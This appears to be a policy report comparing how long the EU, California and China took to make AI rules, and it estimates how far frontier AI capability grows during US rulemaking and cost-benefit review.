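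Under the Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the Commission can change.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts started drafting in autumn 2024. Although the code did not go through the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, it appeared on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, because a company may comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

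The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties started. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, and most of those models will probably be out of use by then.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The largest part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and was due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

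Late technical standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn this into specific tests and procedures. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that date. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies were worried about the August 2026 deadline because they lacked standards and guidelines. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, also says the deadline was delayed partly so that standards could be ready first.

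The standards cannot be the whole explanation, because the postponement was part of a package meant to cut the burden of regulation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes both aims. A government that wanted the duties to start on time could have issued interim guidance. Still, the standards show a drawback of legislators leaving technical detail to outside bodies, since the law could not work well until someone had settled that detail.

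The EU changed the date quickly. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, the member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The change took about eight months from proposal to effect, compared with 39 months for the original Act. The Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that legislators gave this part priority because the deadline was near. A short amendment is much easier to negotiate than a new law, but the EU's normal procedure can evidently move in months when legislators agree and have a deadline.

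Besides loosening the Act, the package banned new categories of AI system and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). As of December 2026, the Act is partly in operation. The duties for general-purpose models apply and the Commission can enforce them, while companies that make hiring software have another year to prepare.

### California's rules on automated decisions

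In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, a privacy law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on several subjects, including automated decisions. The automated-decision rules cover software that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. They give people a right to opt out and to find out how the software was used. They do not address dangerous capabilities in frontier models, but they are a useful case because California requires an economic assessment and a separate legal review, and both left dated records.

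The agency began asking for written comments in September 2021 and published a draft on automated decisions on 27 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*. Voters had set a deadline of July 2022. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, complained in a court brief that the agency had issued only some of the required rules, nine months after that date.

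California law requires a full economic assessment of any rule with an expected impact above $50 million in a year, half the federal threshold. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (21 August 2024) covered a package that included rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. It estimated that the package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, including $835 million for the rules on automated decisions.

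The state's Department of Finance then had 30 days to comment. In its letter of 20 September, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method but found serious problems in the results. For example, the agency had described a $6 billion rise in tax revenue as 0.3% of the total, when the rise was 2% to 3%. The department also asked why the rules would raise investment across the state by nearly 36% by 2036. It could ask for explanations but did not hold the rules back, and the agency published its formal proposal on 22 November.

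Almost a year passed between the draft text and the formal proposal. Part of that time went to the economic assessment and part to public meetings and board discussions. Even if the assessment caused the whole wait, which is unlikely, it would account for about a quarter of the four years from the first request for comments to final approval.

### How the cost estimates changed

The rules met strong opposition from business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom, who argued that they would be expensive, could hold back innovation and exceeded the agency's powers, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. Two leaders whom advocates regarded as pro-consumer had also left the agency. In May 2025 its board voted to narrow the rules. They now apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision, and they no longer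 mention artificial intelligence. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the result as "cut to the bone", the National Law Review reported.

| Estimate | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost, whole package | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| First-year cost, automated-decision rules | $835 million | $143 million |
| Businesses covered by automated-decision rules | 52,326 | 5,233 |
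| Ten-year cost, whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Ten-year benefit, whole package | $186 billion | $282 billion |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) attributes the fall in first-year costs to the narrower scope, lighter audits and a slower start. Some of the fall came from the agency's decision that businesses should already be following a security framework under existing law, so it stopped counting that part of the audit work as a cost of the new rules.

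The rise in benefits is strange, because weaker and later rules should not do more good. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes it to the cumulative fall in cybercrime. But the new estimate covers 2028 to 2037 instead of 2027 to 2036, and in the original figures the savings grow by about half every year. Starting a year later would by itself raise the total to about $285 billion. So the new figure is almost no evidence of whether the narrower rules are better.

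Genest and Williams (2024) disputed the benefits in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* and expected a substantial net loss for businesses, consumers and governments. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the rules, had hired the two consultants, but savings that grow by half every year for a decade are still a weak basis for a forecast.

The agency put a dollar value only on the benefits of preventing cybercrime. On paper, the rules on automated decisions therefore had costs and no benefits, so any cut to them looked like pure savings. The assessment probably helped opponents by giving them an official figure to quote. Richards (2025), who had recently been an official at the US Chamber of Commerce, was still telling the White House that October that California had turned one line of its privacy law into a rule costing half a billion dollars. That is close to the agency's estimate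 of $448 million over ten years. But the governor had also objected on legal grounds, and the board might have retreated even without an estimate.

The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. The state's legal reviewer, the California Office of Administrative Law (2025), received them on 8 August and approved them on 22 September, taking all 30 working days that state law allows. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

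The two outside reviews together took 75 days, or 5% of the four years before approval. The timeline on the agency's web page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*, starts later, with a request for comments in February 2023. Counting from then, the reviews took 8% of the time. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, came from the legislature and needed neither review.

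### China's measures for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT appeared. Public comments closed on 10 May. The regulator approved a final version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Six other government bodies, including the ministries for education, science and industry, also signed it, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The final text is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft was published.

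Chinese ministries file their regulations with the State Council, the country's cabinet, after publishing them, so there was no formal counterpart to OIRA's review. There may have been an informal one, because the regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and political clearance there would leave no public record. The 48-day gap between internal approval and the date on the final text suggests that the regulator was still negotiating with the other six bodies. If so, those bodies were doing some of what other departments do through OIRA in the United States.

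The final rules were much milder than the draft, which Chinese technology companies such as Baidu and SenseTime had commented on. The draft required developers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version asks them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The regulator also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a three-month deadline for stopping a model from repeating illegal content. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) called the final text more balanced. Some provisions became stricter. For example, inspectors may now ask for the training data itself instead of a description.

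China also had earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to build on, so the regulator could require services that might influence public opinion to file their algorithms through an existing system. Without that system, four months would probably have been too short.

The measures for generative AI were unusually quick even for China. The rules on synthetic media had taken nearly a year from draft to effect, in 2022 and early 2023. The regulator's later rules on labeling AI-generated content also took nearly a year, with a draft in September 2024, a final version in March 2025, and effect that September. In October 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to add a provision on AI. A general AI law was in the State Council's legislative plan for 2023, but China had not passed one by the end of 2025.

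### Comparing the dates

| | EU AI Act | California automated-decision rules | China's generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2018 | September 2021 | Not public |
| Formal proposal | 21 April 2021 | 22 November 2024 | 11 April 2023 |
| Adoption | 13 June 2024 | 24 July 2025 | 10 July 2023 |
| Legal effect | 1 August 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 15 August 2023 |
| Companies must comply | 2 August 2025 (general-purpose models) | 1 January 2027 | 15 August 2023 |
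| Proposal to adoption | 1,149 days | 244 days | 90 days |
| Adoption to compliance | 415 days | 526 days | 36 days |
| Outside checks | 124 days | 75 days | None known |

Abolishing the checks would have made little difference in Europe or California. Companies got more than three times as long to prepare as the check took in the EU, and seven times as long in California. Much of China's lead also comes from preparation time, since its regulator gave companies only five weeks. California's agency took eight months from formal proposal to adoption, close to the nine months the US health department took to finish its rule on medical algorithms, including OIRA's review.

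The dates are not strictly comparable. California's agency published a draft a year before its formal proposal, while China's draft of April 2023 was its first public text. The EU was passing a statute, which needed the agreement of an elected parliament and 27 national governments, while California and China were writing rules under existing laws. A US federal agency is in a position more like the California agency's, if Congress has given it the power to act.

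China differs from the other two in many ways that could explain its speed, so that speed cannot be attributed to the lack of a gate. Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's regulation, so the regulator did not need to prepare for a lawsuit. McGarity thought such preparation was the main cause of slow rulemaking in the United States. The regulator's critics were also less free to organize than those who fought California's rules.

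The comparison within the EU is more useful because the same institutions wrote both parts of one law. The duties that skipped the Regulatory Scrutiny Board still took effect more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. They might have taken longer if the Commission had assessed them, but judging by the first assessment, the Board's review itself would have added about four months.

The dates also don't show which government regulates AI most strictly. The chapter *The European Union's AI Act* gives reasons to doubt that the Act, despite its long preparation, will protect people effectively. China's measures contain few penalties of their own, but Chinese officials applied them at once. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public.

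Even so, the Chinese measures would leave out much of what an AI safety rule is meant to cover. They apply only to services offered to the public in China, and they exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without the measures applying.

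## How far behind frontier models would a reviewed rule be?

If a US safety rule took two and a half years to make and AI progress continued at its recent pace, agents could complete tasks roughly 125 times as long when the rule took effect as when the agency began work. Without the two White House reviews, the figure would be roughly 56. Both numbers are illustrations, and they depend more on how fast models improve than on OIRA. The gap matters much more for a rule tied to a particular test, which can be obsolete within months, than for a duty to report accidents, which can last for years.

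### Release dates

If an agency started work on a rule in June 2024 and needed 30 months, the rule would take effect in December 2026. When the agency started, the leading models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table lists some of the two companies' main releases since 2023. Its dates from June 2026 on come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of test scores.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
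|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) |
| 2025 | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August) | Claude 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 (September), GPT-6.2 (November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) |

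OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. GPT-6.2 came 76 days after GPT-6, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1. The last two gaps are each about as long as the average OIRA review in 2025.

Release dates are a poor measure of progress, because companies decide which models get a new version number. But some releases change what a regulator needs to know. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The imaginary agency would have been three months into its work. Without White House reviews, it would have needed about five months less, so it could have started in November and known about o1-preview from the beginning. That would have been useful, but the benefit depends on whether such a release falls within those five months.

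### The length of tasks that agents can do

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, then runs each agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent takes to do them. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

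GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours.

A doubling time is how long a chosen measure of capability takes to double. METR originally found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). With a larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses these estimates, gives the 131-day figure a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

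METR's set of tasks has become too easy for the newest models. METR treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable and had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, using estimates for the rest. In November 2026, its researchers described models' research abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

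Progress may now be faster than the 131-day figure implies. After examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a doubling time of roughly 75 days on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, but from only seven models over less than a year.

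The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve any one model's horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, accept the exponential trend but question whether equal multiples represent equal progress. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent gains may therefore be more substantial than the early ones.

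Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, he finds that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate the length of task an agent can reliably do by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. A constant overstatement would not affect the doubling time, but Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would mean slower doubling in real work. That matters for rules about jobs, but METR's measure is probably more accurate for a safety rule about hacking, because its tasks include cybersecurity and resemble the well-defined problems that an attacker faces.

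### Two benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3%.

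Scores depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that carries the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-6.2's widely reported score of 100% also needed a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 (Mazeika et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Fable 5 reached 15.8% in summer 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Part of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better software around the models.

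That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, or a doubling every three months. But a percentage cannot double for long, so the index can't be used to project several years ahead. Its projects are also well defined and fairly self-contained, and Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean AI could take over whole jobs.

### The capability multiple

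If L is the rule lag and d is the doubling time, capability doubles L/d times while the government makes the rule. The capability multiple, the factor by which capability grows in that time, is therefore 2^(L/d).

A lag of 30 months is close to Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, and 2.5 months is about the length of an average OIRA review in 2025. The doubling times in the table are METR's original estimate, its estimate for the period since 2023, and a slightly faster round number.

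| Rule lag | d = 7 months | d = 4.3 months | d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months, with two reviews | 20 | 125 | 181 |
| 27.5 months, with one review | 15 | 84 | 117 |
| 25 months, with no review | 12 | 56 | 76 |

Suppose AI agents could do 10-minute tasks when an agency began work on a rule. If the length of those tasks doubled every 4.3 months, agents could do tasks of about 21 hours when the rule took effect, or about 9 hours if the agency had skipped both reviews. Either way, the agency would have done its early research on systems that could do little by themselves.

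The two reviews take up five of the 30 months, or a sixth, yet removing them more than halves the multiple. Critics and defenders of OIRA could each quote the figure that suits their argument. The number of doublings is probably the fairest measure. Seven occur in 30 months, and nearly six would still occur in the 25 months that remain without review.

The uncertainty about the rate of progress is larger than the effect of review. For a 30-month lag, the multiple ranges from about 50 to about 370 across the confidence interval for METR's recent doubling time.

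The record since 2023 gives a rough check on the formula. GPT-5's horizon was about 34 times GPT-4's after 29 months, and Opus 4.6's was about 180 times GPT-4's after 35. Both ratios fall between those the formula gives for doubling times of 7 and 4.3 months. The ratios are approximate because the horizon estimates come from slightly different methods.

The table relies on several assumptions:

- Capability keeps doubling at a constant rate.
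- Performance on software tasks is a fair stand-in for whatever makes a model dangerous. Nobody has shown this, and a model could become dangerous in one field well before another.
- The agency fixes the content of the rule on the day it starts work. Agencies actually keep learning until they publish a proposal, and can adjust details afterwards. If the content became fixed only 18 months before the rule took effect, the multiple at 4.3 months would be about 18 instead of 125.
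- Each month without review brings the rule forward by a month. The real saving is probably smaller.

The third and fourth assumptions probably make the gap, and OIRA's part in it, look larger than they are. But OIRA's log leaves out some delay, such as time spent in informal review, which makes both look smaller.

By the same formula, at 131 days per doubling, capability would have grown about 175-fold in the 976 days from ChatGPT's release until the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It would have grown about fourfold in the 258 days from ChatGPT's release until China's measures took effect.

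### Would rules be permanently behind?

Any rule based on what officials knew when they wrote it is behind by the time it takes effect. In that sense every rule is always behind, with or without centralized review, including rules on cars or medicines.

Critics usually mean that rules fall further and further behind. The capability multiple grows only if rulemaking becomes slower or models improve faster. If neither happens, each new rule is behind by the same factor as the last, though the gap in hours of work keeps widening.

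Models have been improving faster. When the doubling time fell from 196 days to 131, an agency would have had to cut its rule lag from 30 months to 20 to stay equally close to the frontier. Abolishing both reviews would have achieved only half of that cut. If the doubling time has halved again, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it may have, the agency would need to finish in 10 months. Two reviews of average length would take half of that time, so the case against them becomes stronger as progress speeds up.

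Officials would struggle to avoid the problem by writing rules for the models they expect, because forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the prediction was much too conservative. An agency would have to forecast 30 months ahead and then defend the forecast in court.

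Regular updates limit how old a rule can get. If an updated version takes effect every U months, and each version takes L months to make, the rule's content is L months old just after an update and L + U months old just before the next. If each version takes 30 months to make and updates take effect every two years, the content is between 30 and 54 months old, or 42 on average. Updating every year instead would cut the average by six months, to 36, which is slightly more than removing both reviews from the two-year cycle would cut it.

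More frequent updates would mean more work for the agency, though. If each version took 30 months and the agency issued one every year, it would have two or three versions in progress at any time. Each would need its own impact assessment and reviews unless the rules for updates were lighter.

Legal scholars call the mismatch between technology and law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) that technology was accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. The figures on AI support his claim about technology. His claim about institutions is weaker for US rulemaking, since most ordinary rules still become final within a year or two of being proposed. OIRA's average review is about a month longer than it was before 2012, a small change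 compared with the drop in the doubling time.

Other scholars doubt that law's lag behind technology is a single problem. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that new technology causes several separate problems, such as uncertainty about how existing law applies, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that no longer serve a purpose. This account fits AI better than the idea of a general lag, because the provisions of an AI safety rule can become outdated at very different speeds.

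### Rules that age quickly and rules that age slowly

Computing thresholds, such as those in the EU's AI Act and the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule, become outdated quickly because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional computing for the rest. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, a model trained with the threshold amount of computing would have a horizon about nine times as long as one trained with the same amount 30 months earlier. Models just under the threshold, which the rule does not cover, would have improved about as much.

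A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time, because cheaper computing lets developers well behind the frontier reach a level that officials set for the leaders. The rule then misses some capable models and covers some ordinary ones.

Tests named in a rule can become outdated even faster. ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolved to a score of 62.7% in six months, less time than the health department took to turn its proposal on medical algorithms into a final rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already reports 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. A rule that applied to any model scoring above 90% on either test would soon fail to separate the most dangerous models from the rest.

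Companies can also dispute whether a rule based on test scores applies to them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model, by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its earlier work. With those settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no listed frontier model had got past the first. If a rule had applied to models scoring above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been exempt when tested with the standard setup and covered when tested with OpenAI's own. Officials would have to specify the setup, and developers would keep finding better ones.

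Other duties depend much less on what models can do. A developer can report a serious incident in the same way whether its model handles 10-minute tasks or week-long ones. A reporting rule does become slightly outdated as new kinds of harm appear that its definition of an incident leaves out, but it could still be useful after two years of procedural delay. The main drawback of delaying such a rule is that nobody has to report anything in the meantime.

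A rule that requires developers to publish and follow a safety plan also stays current, because developers rewrite their plans as their models change. But developers choose what the plans contain, so the government gives up much of its say over how strict the standards are.

Liability rules, which make a company pay for harm it causes, probably become outdated the slowest. A court can judge whether a developer took reasonable care by the standards of the time, so legislators do not have to predict what reasonable care will involve. But courts usually act after the harm has happened, and a developer may not be able to pay for very large harms.

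Most rules combine the two kinds. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would become outdated slowly by itself, but the computing threshold that helps decide who must report becomes outdated quickly. A government could instead apply the duty to whichever companies have the most capable models at the time. That definition would stay current, but a company near the boundary might not know in advance whether it had to comply.

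## Would a compulsory impact assessment hold AI safety rules back?

A compulsory impact assessment would probably not stop a frontier AI rule that the president wanted, but it could stop one with weaker support. That has become more likely since 2024 because some courts now examine costs and benefits more closely, and a presidential order makes agencies offset the cost of most new rules regardless of their benefits.

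In the United States the full assessment is a cost-benefit analysis, which is compulsory only for economically significant rules. In an analysis of an AI safety rule, any benefit of AI that is lost because of the rule counts as a cost, and the harm that the rule prevents counts as a benefit.

### Who could use the assessment against a rule

The agency itself could drop a rule if the assessment was unfavorable, but this seems to be rare. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact on rules. Some agencies write the assessment after choosing the rule, and many assessments are incomplete. Caroline Cecot and Hahn found that only 37 of the 167 economically significant rules they examined from 2015 to 2018 had figures for at least some of the costs and some of the benefits. Agencies differ a lot, though, and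 nobody knows which one would write a frontier AI rule.

OIRA can insist on better analysis, but it has only about 50 staff, and they rarely win arguments with a president's senior advisers. Bridget Dooling, who used to work there, wrote in 2021 that the staff call losing these arguments "getting rolled".

OIRA has more influence over how strict a rule is. If a detailed assessment shows that a weaker version would do nearly as much good for much less money, OIRA's economists have a strong argument for the weaker version. A rule that set a computing threshold or listed compulsory tests would be more open to this argument than a general duty to manage serious risks, which would give economists much less to calculate. A president who merely wanted to do something about AI might not care which version was issued, and the rule could lose most of its force without being rejected.

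Companies often challenge the most expensive rules in court. An ordinary administration wins about 70% of the challenges to its rules, according to the law professors Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore, although the first Trump administration had won only about 10% by July 2019. To win, opponents have to show that the rule breaks a law, usually the ban on "arbitrary or capricious" rules, and not just that its assessment is poor. Judges have traditionally accepted any reasonable explanation for the choices in an assessment.

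A 2013 case was especially encouraging for AI rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had ordered investment funds to hand over data, and the industry complained that the agency had put no number on the benefit of preventing financial crises. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule, saying the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". So in early 2024, an agency could reasonably have expected to defend an AI rule whose benefits it described only in words.

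### Stricter judges

Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, argue that *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis a practical necessity, although the case was about interpreting law rather than economics. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Chevron deference). John Graham ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, and Paul Noe was his counselor.

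The argument starts from the many statutes that let an agency regulate as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a rule is not appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good. *Loper Bright* (2024) cites that decision both on how to read such words and on an agency's duty to reason properly. An agency that had not compared costs with benefits might therefore lose on either ground. Also in 2024, the Court suspended an air pollution plan because EPA had not adequately answered the comments on it.

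Several rules that courts have struck down on these grounds made companies hand over information, as the mildest kind of AI safety rule does. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected a rule that required satellite trackers on charter fishing boats and another that made companies disclose more about buying back their own shares. In 2026 a federal judge in Texas threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule that had tripled the cost of the filings companies make before a merger.

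Graham and Noe favor cost-benefit analysis and chose cases that support their view. These three cases all come from one part of the country, where business groups often prefer to sue. The Washington court had upheld a very similar rule in 2013, so whether an AI reporting rule survives might depend on where its opponents sue.

### Ten repeals for each new rule

President Trump's Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. OMB also gives each agency a yearly limit on the total cost its new rules may add, and can set that limit below zero.

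Benefits do not count toward either requirement. Under OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), a significant rule that cost $200 million a year would generally need ten repeals that together saved at least as much, even if the agency had shown that the rule would prevent $2 billion of harm. The agency must also weigh benefits against costs under the 1993 order.

The requirement to make ten repeals for each new rule is easier to meet than it sounds. A department counts as one agency, so Commerce could offset an AI rule with repeals anywhere in the department. It can also save repeals from one year to the next. Some proposals from before January 2025 count as repeals if the agency formally withdraws them, so the SEC may already have one of the ten it would need for a new AI rule because it withdrew its proposal on predictive software.

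Trump's first administration required agencies to repeal two rules for each new one, a much milder requirement than ten to one. GAO asked five agencies about it in 2021, and three said they had not postponed any planned rules. But the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects, including rules on commercial fishing vessels. The requirement seems to have mattered most for safety rules that no senior official was pushing.

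The order exempts national security rules, but OMB reads the exemption narrowly, so it may not cover a rule on AI models that can hack or help build weapons. For a rule to qualify, the agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit, and OIRA must agree that the agency has good cause to skip notice and comment. An agency that had time to consult the public would struggle to show good cause. In an emergency, or when a deadline set by Congress or a court is close, an agency can usually issue the rule first and find the rules to repeal later.

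### Why AI risk is hard to value

When NHTSA assessed its automatic braking rule, it could start from the number of people who die in crashes each year. An agency assessing an AI safety rule has no comparable record, because AI has caused no disaster on the scale that such rules are mainly meant to prevent. The agency would also learn little from a long period without one. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 500 a year, ten years would pass without one 98% of the time.

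It is also hard to say how much difference a rule would make. Cass Sunstein (2014), a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, notes that regulators may be unable to specify the probabilities of risks such as financial meltdowns and terrorist attacks. A developer required to test its models might still miss dangerous behavior, or might have run the same tests without the rule.

Each new model also changes the baseline, which is the world without the rule that the agency uses to measure the rule's effects. New abilities can raise the risk, while better voluntary safeguards reduce both the cost and the benefit of making them compulsory. Figures that were reasonable when the agency wrote them might describe models that are no longer in use when the rule takes effect.

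Compliance costs are easier to estimate than benefits, because companies can say what they would spend on staff and testing. Impact assessments therefore often give a precise cost but no figure for the benefits, as in the EU's assessment of the AI Act and California's assessment of its rules on automated decisions.

### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can still calculate how large those benefits would have to be to justify the cost. This is called break-even analysis, and Sunstein has recommended it to financial regulators facing serious gaps in knowledge. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents it as a way for analysts to help with what is ultimately a value judgment for the president and his appointees.

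A rule that costs $200 million a year and guards against a $1 trillion disaster would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points ($200 million divided by $1 trillion).

The 1 in 5,000 is the reduction in the yearly chance of a disaster, not the chance itself. If the rule would prevent only a tenth of such disasters, the chance without the rule has to be at least 1 in 500 a year. The table shows how this minimum changes with the size of the loss and the effectiveness of the rule.

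| Loss from the disaster | Cut in yearly chance needed | Yearly chance needed if the rule prevents 10% of disasters | Yearly chance needed if it prevents 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

An agency can also express the loss in lives. US agencies have valued preventing one death at about $9 million, which Sunstein (2024) treats as standard. At that value, 111,000 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $1 trillion, and a rule costing $200 million a year would break even by preventing 23 deaths a year.

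To defend the 1 in 5,000, an agency would need to do several things:

- Describe a specific disaster, such as an attack on the power grid, and show how it would cost $1 trillion.
- Explain how a frontier model would make the disaster more likely, using test results, incidents that stopped short of disaster, and structured surveys of experts.
- Show how the rule would break that chain of events, and how often it would fail.
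- Count the full cost, including useful products that arrive later. If delay raised the cost to $1 billion a year, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance by 1 in 1,000.

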